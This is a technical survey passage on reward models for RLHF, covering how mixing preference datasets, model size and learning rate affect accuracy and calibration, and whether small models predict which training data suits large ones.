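These experiments used one dataset at a time. They show which data suit which test, but a model trained on a mixture of two datasets may not perform like the average of models trained on each.

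### Newer experiments with mixtures

Malik and colleagues combined the Tulu preference data, which has 270,000 pairs judged by GPT-4o, with the Skywork data, which has 80,000 pairs selected from existing collections. The table shows their best RewardBench 2 results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, two of the five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Domain | Llama, Tulu data | Llama, Skywork data | Llama, both | Qwen, Tulu data | Qwen, Skywork data | Qwen, both |
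|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 75.4 | 62.5 | 74.3 | 69.1 | 60.6 | 74.7 |
| Instructions | 45.0 | 38.1 | 44.4 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 44.4 |
| Maths | 63.9 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 64.5 | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| Safety | 86.7 | 92.0 | 89.6 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 79.8 |
| Focus | 76.2 | 92.3 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 81.4 |
| Ties | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |
| Average | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

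The Skywork data gave a higher average score than the Tulu data for all five base models, with less than a third as many pairs. Combining the two datasets raised the average by 1.5 to 8.8 points over Skywork alone, but lowered the focus score for all five models and the safety score for four.

Qwen's 8.8-point gain depends heavily on how the benchmark averages its domains. The ties domain has only 102 prompts but contributes 5.3 of those points. If domains were weighted by number of prompts, the gain would be 4.9 points.

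The mixture contains 350,000 pairs, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety from that of more data. Malik and colleagues note that using only part of each dataset made the results worse. They also used the benchmark itself to pick the best run for each combination of base model and data, which favours combinations with more runs. Anthropic's design controls for size by keeping the total fixed, but each harmlessness pair it adds then replaces a helpfulness pair. *OpenGenAlign* (2025), a dataset for open-ended generation from long inputs, adds its new pairs to a fixed sample of 50,000 from eight older datasets, which keeps all the old data but increases the total. A third model, trained on the old sample plus as many extra old pairs as there are new ones, would show how much of any improvement comes from size.

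The Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an earlier Skywork model with the same base. Skywork's data mixture grew from about 80,000 preference pairs to 26 million, but the way pairs were selected also changed. Liu and colleagues used language models to tag each pair in their initial pool by task type and how controversial it was, partly to keep the mixture diverse. They also searched for pairs similar to those the reward model got wrong, so its weaknesses affected the proportions of the mixture. After testing different versions of the data, they concluded that careful selection mattered as well as scale.

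Liu and colleagues' selection method could harm calibration even as it improves accuracy. The pipeline keeps a label if it matches an earlier reward model's prediction and sends many of the others for relabelling. If 30% of people prefer the less popular response in a pair, relabelling may remove many of their labels from the training data. A model trained on that data would overestimate how much ordinary annotators agree. The benchmarks they use wouldn't reveal this, because they mostly test whether the better response gets the higher score.

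*RewardUQ* measures calibration after training on UltraFeedback, Skywork or Tulu, one dataset at a time, and tests every model on RewardBench. The ranking of its methods changed with the training data. A Bayesian method did best in most cases but fell behind an ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The search for settings excluded any with an ECE above 0.05, but it used only UltraFeedback. Models trained on the other two datasets had no such check, so a difference in calibration between datasets could come from the settings rather than the training data.

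*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gives closer evidence on mixing, though from a related task. It trains linear probes, which are small models that read a language model's internal state, to predict whether the language model will answer a question correctly. Probes trained on both trivia and school maths generally had the best Brier scores on those subjects and on harder questions of the same kinds. On MMLU and GPQA, two broader tests of knowledge, probes trained on a single dataset were sometimes better. The Brier score also improves when a probe separates easy questions from hard ones, so these results don't measure calibration alone.

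| Source | Training data compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Helpfulness alone, or with harmlessness | Accuracy by margin |
| Bai and colleagues | Different proportions and loss weights | Accuracy |
| Shen and colleagues | Four datasets, separately | Accuracy, and ECE with flipped labels |
| Malik and colleagues | Two datasets, separately and together | Accuracy and the ties score |
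| Liu and colleagues | Versions of one large mixture | Benchmark scores |
| *RewardUQ* | Three datasets, separately | Accuracy and ECE |
| *On Calibration of Large Language Models* | Two datasets, separately and together | Brier score of probes |

Of the reward model experiments in the table, only Anthropic's plots compare calibration with and without mixing, and their test data changed too. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train one model on each of two datasets and a third on both, using the same total number of pairs for each model. They would then test all three models on each dataset separately and report the accuracy, log loss and best temperature for every combination. If the mixed model needed a different temperature on helpfulness pairs than the model trained on helpfulness alone, mixing would have changed calibration on those pairs. About 5,000 test pairs of each kind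 would be enough to detect a 10% change.

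## How accuracy and calibration change with model size

A reward model with 70 billion parameters costs far more to train than one with 1 billion, so researchers run most experiments on small models and hope that the results hold for large ones. If accuracy and calibration followed regular trends with size, researchers could use small models to predict both for a large model. Developers of language models already use such trends, called scaling laws, to predict a large model's loss from several small ones. The published trends for reward models cover accuracy or log loss on particular kinds of data, and some break down within the range of sizes that people use. There are only scattered measurements of how calibration changes with size.

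### Anthropic's accuracy formula

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic trained reward models of seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. With helpfulness comparisons alone, accuracy roughly followed

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}},$$

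where $D$ is the number of training comparisons and $P$ the number of parameters. Bai and colleagues don't state the base of the logarithm, and the size of the effects depends on it.

| Base of the logarithm | Doubling the data | Doubling the parameters | From 13 million to 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 points | 0.7 points | 8.4 points |
| $e$ (natural logarithm) | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 5.8 points |
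| 10 | 0.5 points | 0.2 points | 2.5 points |

The logarithms are most likely natural. If so, a 4,000-fold increase in parameters adds less than 6 points of accuracy. Whatever the base, doubling the data adds as much accuracy as making the model 4.4 times larger ($2^{15/7}$). This ratio helps a developer choose between paying annotators and paying for computing power.

The formula can't hold at every size, because the accuracy it predicts has no upper limit. With natural logarithms and 80,000 comparisons, it predicts 80% accuracy at about 9,000 trillion parameters. If annotators disagree so often that the best possible accuracy is 77%, accuracy has to level off well before that size, and we can't tell where from a fit to models far below the 77% ceiling.

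Test-set noise also makes the slope hard to measure with small models. The usual 5% split leaves about 4,800 helpfulness pairs, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points at 70% accuracy, while moving up one model size adds only about 1 point. A line fitted to the four smallest models, which go up to about 800 million parameters, and extended to 52 billion is supposed to forecast a gain of 2.9 points, but its margin of error is 2.7 points either way if the errors are independent. Testing every model on the same pairs would narrow the margin, because the models would then share part of their error.

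### The exception for summaries

Bai and colleagues found less regular trends when they mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, and no simple trend when they trained on comparisons of summaries. With the summary data, the learning curves changed sharply between models with a few hundred million parameters and models with a few billion. A model with 6 billion parameters had written the summaries, and they suggest that this may be connected.

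A reward model much weaker than the model that wrote the responses may not notice mistakes in them. If so, the break should move when a larger or smaller model writes the responses, and a small reward model would fall below the break on most current datasets, because their responses come from strong models. This is a guess, but an experiment could test it with two sets of summaries.

Other effects of size are just as mixed. Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data, but not consistently less sensitive to flipped labels. Bai and colleagues also warn against naively extrapolating from small models, but they are referring to policies rather than reward models. RLHF made small policies worse at many standard language tests and large ones better.

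### Fifteen million pairs of forum answers

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for scaling laws with far more data. They took 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass through the pairs and measured log loss on tests from other sources during training. Some of the losses followed a power law, falling by about the same percentage each time the training data doubled.

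| Test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: well-written responses that are wrong, incomplete or off-topic | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective: code, maths, knowledge, precise instructions | No improvement on any test | Falls slightly on two tests, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all tests |
| Subjective: preferences of chatbot users, trained annotators and GPT-4 | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | No lasting fall |
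| Harmlessness, from a benchmark called RMB | Loss falls | Levels off | Loss rises |

On two of these rows, the small models' results would have been a poor guide to the largest model's. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, more forum data made no difference to the smallest model and made the middle one worse, but the largest improved steadily. On harmlessness, more data helped the smallest model but hurt the one with 72 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues attribute this decline to questions that only look harmful, such as questions about weapons in a video game. As training went on, their models became more cautious about such questions while still recognising the harmful ones.

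Three sizes are enough to show that the trends differ, but too few to establish a law relating loss to the number of parameters. The power laws in this work describe how one model's loss changes as it is trained on more data. Even that kind of trend was interrupted after about 12.6 million pairs, when the training loss of the 72-billion-parameter model suddenly dropped just as its gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a better representation of preferences. It is hard to know from a single run whether the drop would happen again, or at the same point.

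Accuracy on held-out forum pairs rose with both model size and training. The irregular results come from using a model trained on forum votes to predict other people's preferences.

### Why the subjective tests showed no trend

Wang and colleagues suspect that style hides some of the improvement on subjective tests. They measured each response's length and counted its lists, headings and bold passages. On forum pairs, their models preferred the longer answer more consistently than voters did, but this preference weakened in larger models and with more training. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs where voters chose the longer answer and 57% on pairs where they chose the shorter one. Nearly all the later improvement came from the second group.

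If the annotators of a subjective test like long responses, a small reward model that favours length scores higher for it, and a large one that no longer favours length loses that advantage. To remove the effect, Wang and colleagues predicted the labels from a weighted sum of the reward margin and the style differences, with weights fitted to the test labels. On the tests labelled by chatbot users' votes and by GPT-4, the correction mattered more for larger models and longer training. It made little difference on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model beat the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective tests and came slightly behind on the one labelled by GPT-4.

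More training didn't help on these tests, even after the correction. A wrong score scale can't be the reason, because fitting a weight to the margin has the same effect as temperature scaling. Wang and colleagues leave the question open but suggest that forum voters and the test annotators may also disagree about things other than style.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) supports the part of this account about size. Its reward models ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters. The larger ones performed better, and the smaller ones' scores depended more on a response's style than on its overall quality.

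### The same training data at two sizes

Wang and colleagues also trained ordinary reward models on about 800,000 preference pairs, without the forum data. Their results allow a direct comparison of accuracy at 7 and 72 billion parameters.

| Test | 7 billion | 72 billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes of chatbot users | 65.5% | 67.6% | +2.1 |
| Maths, first test | 78.8% | 79.1% | +0.3 |
| Maths, second test | 76.0% | 87.5% | +11.5 |
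| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.6% | 78.5% | +11.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.8% | 62.2% | +5.4 |
| Responses with inserted factual errors | 57.0% | 77.1% | +20.2 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 66.8% | 63.7% | −3.1 |

The gain on users' votes is close to the 1.6 points that Anthropic's formula predicts for this increase in size (again with natural logarithms), although the models and data are unrelated. The two maths tests draw their problems from the same collection but use different responses, and one shows a gain of 11.5 points while the other shows almost none. So maths accuracy doesn't have a single trend with size, even for one pair of models.

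Other model families are no more uniform:

- *CodeScaler* (2026) reports 78.8%, 82.9% and 84.1% on RM-Bench for reward models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trend is smooth, but a line on a logarithmic scale through the first two sizes would have predicted 86.1% for the third.
- Three Qwen1.5 chat models that Lambert and colleagues tested on the first RewardBench scored 68.7 at 7 billion parameters, 69.8 at 14 billion and 68.2 at 72 billion. These models supply a reward indirectly, through the probabilities they give to each response.
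- *RM-R1* (2025) points out that some public reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters beat versions with 20 or 27 billion from the same developers. Its own models, which write out their reasoning before judging, gained more from training as they grew. It extends a straight line through three sizes, from 7 to 32 billion, down to 3 billion and up to 72 billion.
- In *RMGAP* (2026), a general-purpose model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to act as a judge, was right on 69.8% of pairs. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion was right on 70.0%.

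The last comparison confounds size with training, because models from different developers differ in both. Measuring a trend with size requires models that differ only in size, but even within a family, the larger model may have been trained on different data or tuned less carefully.

### POLAR's power laws

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the cleanest scaling laws, for a two-stage training method called POLAR. In the first stage, the reward model is given a prompt with two responses from one language model and a third from another, and learns to score the two from the same model higher. This requires no human labeling, because the researchers know which model wrote each response. In the second stage, they train the reward model on a smaller set of human rankings so that its scores reflect what people like.

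Dou and colleagues trained five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters and fitted the validation loss $L$ to the number of parameters $N$ and the computing power $C$:

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}, \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}.$$

Both curves fit closely, with $R^2$ of about 0.99. The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters lowers the loss by only 2.9%, and halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters. Over the range of the fit, the value of the first formula falls only from 0.42 to 0.37.

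This loss measures how well a reward model tells language models apart, so the law doesn't directly predict accuracy on human preferences. For the two POLAR models the team later used, with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, the first formula predicts losses of 0.36 and 0.34. After the second stage, the two had similar accuracy on human preferences (the larger led by 1.3 points on science and technology questions, for example), but policies trained with the larger one did noticeably better.

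A pure power law is also the wrong form for loss on human labels, because it approaches zero as the model grows. If annotators split 70 to 30 on every pair, no reward model can have an expected log loss below 0.61. A fit to human preferences needs a constant for this floor, and small models whose loss is still far above the floor give a poor estimate of it.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) fit the quality of trained policies against the size of the judge, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They describe the fits as a summary of their runs, not a prediction for new sizes.

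### Calibration from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters

*RewardUQ* measures calibration across the widest range of model sizes. It trains reward models from Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and tests them on RewardBench, though it uses two of its four methods only up to 4 billion parameters because of the compute they require. Expected calibration error (ECE) was mostly below 0.10 at every size.

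A large trend could still exist within that range. For example, if reward models of two sizes were both right on 80% of pairs, but one was 70% confident and the other 90% confident, both would have an ECE of 0.10, even though the second model's margins would be 2.6 times as large. The reliability diagrams cover only models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In those diagrams, the smaller models clustered near 50% and were otherwise slightly overconfident.

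*RewardUQ* uses a ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. This score improved less and less as models grew, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence in large models. Accuracy rose or levelled off with size, but confident mistakes declined more slowly than confident correct predictions increased.

I doubt that these results show worse calibration. A model that gives 95% to its favoured response in 500 pairs should be wrong on 25 of them, while a model that never goes above 60% may make no confident mistakes, and both can be perfectly calibrated. As accuracy rises, each confident mistake also lowers the score more, and each confident correct prediction adds less to it. On 100 pairs, a confident mistake lowers the score by 1/52 of a point if the model is right on 60 pairs and by 1/36 if it is right on 80. Some of the diminishing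 returns would therefore appear even if larger models were no more overconfident than small ones.

The failure at 32 billion parameters is clearer. For the ensemble of 20 small networks on a frozen general-purpose Qwen3 model, the calibration error of the probability bounds rose sharply at that size, with no sign of it at smaller sizes, so the lower bounds were too often above the observed frequencies. Across the other methods and sizes, this error typically stayed below 0.04. *RewardUQ* suggests that large models can overfit here. This is plausible because larger language models pass longer lists of numbers to the small networks, which gives those networks more weights to fit to the same preference data. But the researchers also chose the training settings separately for each size, and an unlucky choice at 32 billion could have a similar effect.

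### Why a smooth loss can hide uneven changes

Log loss depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a smooth loss curve doesn't determine how either one changes with model size. The table shows three invented families of reward models. Within each model, every prediction has the same confidence. All three families have the same log loss at each size, and it falls by 5% or 6% from one size to the next.

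| Size | Log loss | Family A: accuracy, ECE | Family B: accuracy, ECE | Family C: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.59 | 72%, 0 | 80%, 0.20 | 72%, 0 |
| Second | 0.55 | 76%, 0 | 80%, 0.15 | 77%, 0.07 |
| Third | 0.53 | 78%, 0 | 80%, 0.10 | 81%, 0.09 |
| Largest | 0.50 | 80%, 0 | 80%, 0 | 85%, 0.10 |

As models get larger, Family A becomes more accurate and stays calibrated. Family B starts out underconfident and only the scale of its scores improves, so best-of-N sampling would gain nothing from the larger models. Family C gains the most accuracy but becomes overconfident, which offsets part of the improvement in loss. A developer who extrapolated the loss would make the same forecast for all three families.

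Accuracy can also jump while the loss changes gradually, because a pair counts as right only once its margin passes zero. Suppose a group of pairs all mislead small models in the same way, and the margin in favour of the chosen response rises with model size from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5. The log loss on those pairs falls gradually, from 1.31 to 0.97, 0.69, 0.47 and 0.31, but accuracy goes from 0% to 100% around the middle step. In a varied test set, the margins cross zero at different model sizes, which smooths the accuracy curve. The zero threshold could explain part of the sharp change that Bai and colleagues saw in accuracy on summaries. It can't explain why only the largest forum-trained model improved on every objective test, because Wang and colleagues measured the loss itself.

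Margins can also grow without much change in accuracy. *SoliReward* (2025), which trains reward models for generated video, found that moving up to 8 billion parameters improved accuracy only modestly on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, accuracy rose by up to 5 points, and the average margin in one category nearly doubled, from 2.95 to 5.51. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters improved accuracy little further, and the margins on unfamiliar data shrank. A temperature fitted at one of these sizes could be badly wrong at the next.

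Because ECE ignores the direction of the error, its trend can also reverse as models grow. Suppose that average confidence minus accuracy rises steadily with size, from −6 points to −3, 0, 3 and 6. The ECE is then at least 0.06, 0.03, 0, 0.03 and 0.06. Someone who tested only the first three sizes would expect the larger models to be very well calibrated, but they are overconfident.

The signed gap between confidence and accuracy is easier to extrapolate, and so is the temperature that minimises log loss at each size. If the best temperature is 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 at three successive sizes, the fourth model will probably need a value above 1. Once that model exists, a few hundred labelled pairs would be enough to roughly check this prediction.

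## Choosing training data with small reward models

A developer choosing between preference datasets only needs to know which one would make a large reward model most accurate, not how accurate that model would be. The developer can find this out by training a small model on each dataset, even if the small models are much less accurate, as long as the datasets rank in the same order by accuracy at both sizes. Mixture proportions, filters and training settings can be compared in the same way.

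### Three measures of transfer

Suppose a developer trains a small and a large reward model on each of five data mixtures, with the same test pairs throughout.

| Mixture | Small model | Rank | Large model | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.0% | 4 | 71.9% | 4 |
| B | 66.4% | 3 | 72.6% | 2 |
| C | 67.1% | 1 | 72.4% | 3 |
| D | 65.2% | 5 | 71.0% | 5 |
| E | 66.9% | 2 | 72.8% | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares the two orders. With $k$ candidates, and $d_i$ as the difference between the two ranks of candidate $i$, it is

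$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 6}{5 \times 24} = 0.7.$$

Identical orders have a correlation of 1, reversed orders have a correlation of −1, and unrelated orders average 0. With only five candidates, two unrelated orders have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

Sign agreement is the share of candidate pairs in which the same candidate wins at both sizes. Five mixtures make ten pairs, and eight of them have the same winner at both sizes, so sign agreement is 80%. Guessing would give 50% on average. The exceptions are C against B and C against E, where C wins only at the small size.

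The accuracy lost is the large model's accuracy with its best mixture minus its accuracy with the mixture that ranks first with the small model. Here that mixture is C, so the loss is 72.8 − 72.4 = 0.4 points. This is the most useful of the three measures for a developer, since confusing two nearly equal mixtures lowers accuracy only slightly. If the developer tried the small model's top two mixtures at the large size, the loss would be zero, because they include E, the large model's best mixture.

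A loss of 0.4 points is smaller than the sampling error. The test set has 2,000 pairs, and exactly one of any two models is right on 14% of them, so the difference in accuracy between two models has a standard error of 0.84 points, as in the earlier paired comparison. Even if all five mixtures were equally good, the measured loss would average about 0.7 points, because one of the large models would score highest by chance.

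Noise also limits sign agreement. Suppose one mixture is truly 1 point better than another at both sizes. With the same standard error, each test would show the correct sign 88% of the time, and the two signs would match only about 80% of the time.

### Reward models trained on the same datasets at different sizes

Shen and colleagues compared four datasets using reward models with 350 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. At every size, UltraFeedback led on RewardBench's chat category and SafeRLHF led on its safety category. SafeRLHF's lead was larger with the smaller models, so their results predicted the winner but exaggerated its advantage. The datasets also stopped yielding much improvement in the same order at every size.

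Training on dissimilar responses helped mainly at 350 million parameters and did little for larger models. Shen and colleagues used a small language model to convert each response into a list of numbers, then kept pairs whose cosine similarity, a measure of how alike two such lists are, was below 0.8. They offer two possible explanations for the result. The model that measured similarity has only about 33 million parameters, so it may miss distinctions that matter for a much larger reward model. Or the value of a pair may depend on what the reward model's base model has already learned. A developer who tested this filter only on the smallest model would have adopted a rule that barely helped the others.

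Differences other than size can also change how models rank datasets. In the same experiments, the four datasets can be ranked by how much accuracy a model keeps when 30% of its training labels are flipped. The rank correlation between the 350-million-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter base model, which is 20 times as large, is 0.8. The correlation between the 7-billion-parameter base model and its chat version is 0. These figures are weak evidence because they come from only four datasets, but they suggest that a small base model may be a poor stand-in for a large chat model for reasons unrelated to size.

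Wang and colleagues, who also trained reward models on forum votes, compared a wider range of model sizes. They trained models with 7 and 72 billion parameters on three ordinary preference datasets and ran the same 18 tests on each model. The averages below include their correction for style.

| Training data | Pairs | Average accuracy, 7 billion | Average accuracy, 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
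| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 75.8% | 78.0% |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 76.7% | 79.6% |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 78.6% | 82.0% |

The datasets rank in the same order by average score at both sizes. On 14 of the 18 individual tests, the dataset that scored highest at 7 billion parameters also scored highest at 72 billion, and on another it tied for first. The largest loss from choosing the dataset with the smaller model was 0.7 points.

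Most of this success comes from the easy choice of RLHFlow, which is by far the largest dataset and usually wins. The score difference between RLHFlow and HelpSteer2 has the same sign at both model sizes on 17 of the 18 tests, and the difference between RLHFlow and UltraFeedback does on 15. The difference between HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback has the same sign on only 10 tests, barely more than chance. Always choosing the largest dataset, without training any small models, would have picked the winner at 72 billion parameters on 12 tests and tied on one. On one harmlessness test, however, that rule would have lost 9.1 points, and using the 7-billion-parameter results would have avoided the loss.

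Wang and colleagues also used the 7-billion-parameter model to choose their forum data. They compared 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and StackExchange beat the runner-up by 2.6 to 11.6 points on five benchmarks. They then used StackExchange for all their larger runs. Gaps of that size seem unlikely to reverse at 72 billion parameters, but they didn't train a model that large on the other forums to check.

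Liu and colleagues trained all the final Skywork-Reward-V2 models on the same 26 million pairs but started from different base models, so their results can be used to test whether a choice between two base model families transfers.

| Base models compared | RewardBench 2: Qwen, Llama | RM-Bench: Qwen, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B | 68.3, 64.3 | 78.7, 76.3 |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 75.5, 74.7 | 81.6, 81.1 |
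| Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2, 84.1 | 82.6, 92.8 |

Qwen leads in the first two rows, perhaps because its models there have more parameters than the Llama models. When both models have 8 billion parameters, Llama leads by 6 points on one benchmark and 10 on the other. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model comes from a different release, and models in the same family may be built differently. A developer who chose Qwen based on the small models would have lost far more points than in any of the dataset comparisons.

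### The same data curve at three sizes

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* studies how much a policy can gain from a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters replaces the human annotators and labels up to 300,000 pairs of responses. Smaller reward models are trained on those labels and then pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The gain is measured by the large model's score for the selected responses, using the number of responses per prompt that gives the highest score.

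The theory treats this as picking the largest of many random draws. If responses have independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method of using the comparisons can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ limits how far the policy may move from its starting point and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The square root of a logarithm appears because the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log n}$, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ responses. Nothing in the bound depends on the size of the reward model, so there is some reason to expect the same form at every size.

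The measured gains fitted $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ closely for all three reward models. With noiseless labels and best-of-N sampling, $R^2$ was 0.992 at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.989 at 1.7 billion and 0.972 at 4 billion. At the smallest size, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well (0.990), and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two forms are hard to tell apart from 600 to 300,000 comparisons because the square-root form is nearly a straight line in $\log M$ over that range, with each doubling of the data adding between 10% and 13% of the total gain it predicts. The study has no run with noisy labels at 4 billion parameters.

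A shared form helps decide how much data to buy, but it doesn't establish which dataset is best. That ranking depends on the constants $a$ and $b$, which could differ for each dataset at each size. The experiment varied the number of comparisons from one source and did not compare sources.

### Small runs in pretraining

Researchers have tested whether results from small models hold for larger ones much more thoroughly in pretraining, where a language model learns to predict the next word from large collections of text. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 language models on 25 text collections, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the collections with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which collection would be better at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs. Eight methods of extrapolating from several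 sizes did no better with the same amount of computation.

Some of the remaining 20% must be close calls. At 1 billion parameters, changing only the random seed produced a standard deviation in accuracy of up to 2 points for some collections. Magnusson and colleagues found better agreement on tests where scores differed widely between collections or varied little between repeated runs. They also saw the collections' curves cross as models grew, though real crossings were hard to distinguish from noise.

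The choice of metric also mattered. Small models fail most programming problems, so their accuracy hardly distinguishes between collections. When Magnusson and colleagues instead used the probability that small models gave to the correct answer, sign agreement rose from close to chance to 80% on two programming tests. The change did not help on two maths tests. For reward models, the natural equivalent is log loss, measured after fitting a temperature to each model.

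In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) also found strong transfer. Across ten training sets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters correlated closely with those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much computing power. The correlation sometimes held even where the small models' accuracy was no better than chance. It was weaker for models with 40 million parameters on two of the six tests, both about answering factual questions.

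The best proportions for a mixture may transfer less well from small models to large ones than a choice between whole datasets. Yen, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixture Optimization*, trained 472 language models on varying mixtures of five sources and estimated that the best mixture changed with model size. Smaller runs still helped predict loss at 1 billion parameters. A predictor fitted to half of the runs at that size explained 66% to 86% of the variance in loss for the other half, depending on the test text. Adding the runs at 700 million parameters raised this to between 92% and 99%, and adding all the runs at smaller sizes made little further difference. Each run lasted only 196 training steps. For reward models, Anthropic found that the proportions of helpfulness and harmlessness data mattered less for large models, which suggests that a slightly wrong mixture may at least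 do less harm there.

### The learning rate

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a model's weights, can change which dataset looks best even when model size is fixed. Wang, Wu and colleagues (*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, 2025) trained a model with 125 million parameters on a web text collection and on a version with more of the repetition removed. The original collection looked better at one common learning rate but worse at a slightly higher one.

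They explain this by looking at a single training step. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ the gradient of the training loss, and $g_{\text{val}}$ and $H$ the gradient and curvature of the validation loss, the validation loss changes by about

$$-\eta\, g_{\text{val}}\cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^{\top} H g.$$

The first term measures how well the training data point towards lower validation loss, and the second how much a large step overshoots. Suppose one step of size $\eta$ changes the loss by $-\eta + 4\eta^2$ on dataset A and by $-0.9\eta + 2\eta^2$ on dataset B. At $\eta = 0.01$ the changes are −0.0096 and −0.0088, so A looks better. At $\eta = 0.1$ they are −0.06 and −0.07, so B looks better.

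Wang, Wu and colleagues compared the rankings of 23 datasets from small models and a larger one. The rank correlation was below 0.75 when the small models used standard learning rates and above 0.92 when they used much lower ones. The larger model was tuned separately for each dataset, as a developer would do before a final run, whereas *DataDecide* used one configuration per model size for all its datasets. A high score in *DataDecide* could therefore partly reflect settings that suit the same datasets at both sizes.

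Lowering the learning rate to fix a reward model is risky if calibration matters. After one pass through the data at a very low rate, the margins may still be close to zero, so the model would predict about 50% for every pair. Its expected calibration error would then be roughly its accuracy minus 50%, and the dataset that produced the most accurate model would appear to have produced the worst calibrated one.

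The pretraining studies are only indirect evidence about reward models for other reasons too. Pretraining starts from random weights, while a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, and the small and large starting models may have learned from different text. Preference labels are also noisier than the next word in a document, and the differences between preference datasets may be too small for the accuracy test to detect. The largest models in these studies had 1 billion parameters, the smallest size used in many reward model experiments.

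Small reward models can filter the preference pairs used to train a policy. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) reports that its results changed little with the settings of the small reward models, although one with 3 billion parameters worked better than one with 1 billion. The paper shows that small models can select useful data, but it doesn't test whether they rank datasets in the same order as a large reward model.

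### Rankings by calibration

Shen and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a preference dataset report the calibration error of a reward model trained on it. There appears to be no published test of whether the dataset that gives the best-calibrated small reward model also gives the best-calibrated large one, so it isn't clear that the error measured at one model size is a good guide to the error at another.

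Work on image classifiers gives some reason for caution. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026), the smallest networks had the lowest calibration error despite poor accuracy. In one of the two network families tested, the error peaked at a middle size, where average confidence was 83% and accuracy 72%. *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023) ranked network designs by calibration error on two image datasets and found no correlation between the rankings. Among the 1,000 most accurate designs, the correlation was negative. That experiment changed the data rather than the size of the networks, so it shows only that such rankings can be fragile.

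Rankings by calibration error can also reverse when every model changes in the same way. Suppose small models trained on mixtures A and B are underconfident by 4 and 8 points, so A has the lower error. If scaling up raises average confidence by 10 points more than accuracy for both mixtures, the large models are overconfident by 6 and 2 points, and B has the lower error. Confidence minus accuracy is still higher for A, and fitting a separate temperature for each model would remove much of the difference. It therefore makes more sense to choose data by accuracy and by log loss after temperature scaling, and to calibrate only the final model.

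### Checking transfer at two or three sizes

A developer can test whether small models are a reliable guide before relying on them:

1. Choose the candidates and give each the same number of training pairs, unless the amount of data is part of the choice. Use base models of the same kind at every size, and keep one test set for all of them.
2. Train the smallest model on each candidate with two random seeds and two learning rates. If the winner changes with the seed or the rate, treat the leading candidates as tied.
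3. Train a middle-sized model on every candidate, including those that did badly. Testing only the leaders would leave mostly close calls and make transfer look worse than it is.
4. Calculate the rank correlation, the sign agreement and the accuracy lost between the two sizes, for each domain as well as overall. To get margins of error, bootstrap all three measures by conversation.
5. If clear differences keep their sign and the accuracy lost is within its margin of error, train the target model on the two or three best candidates. Otherwise, rely on the middle size and take more candidates forward.
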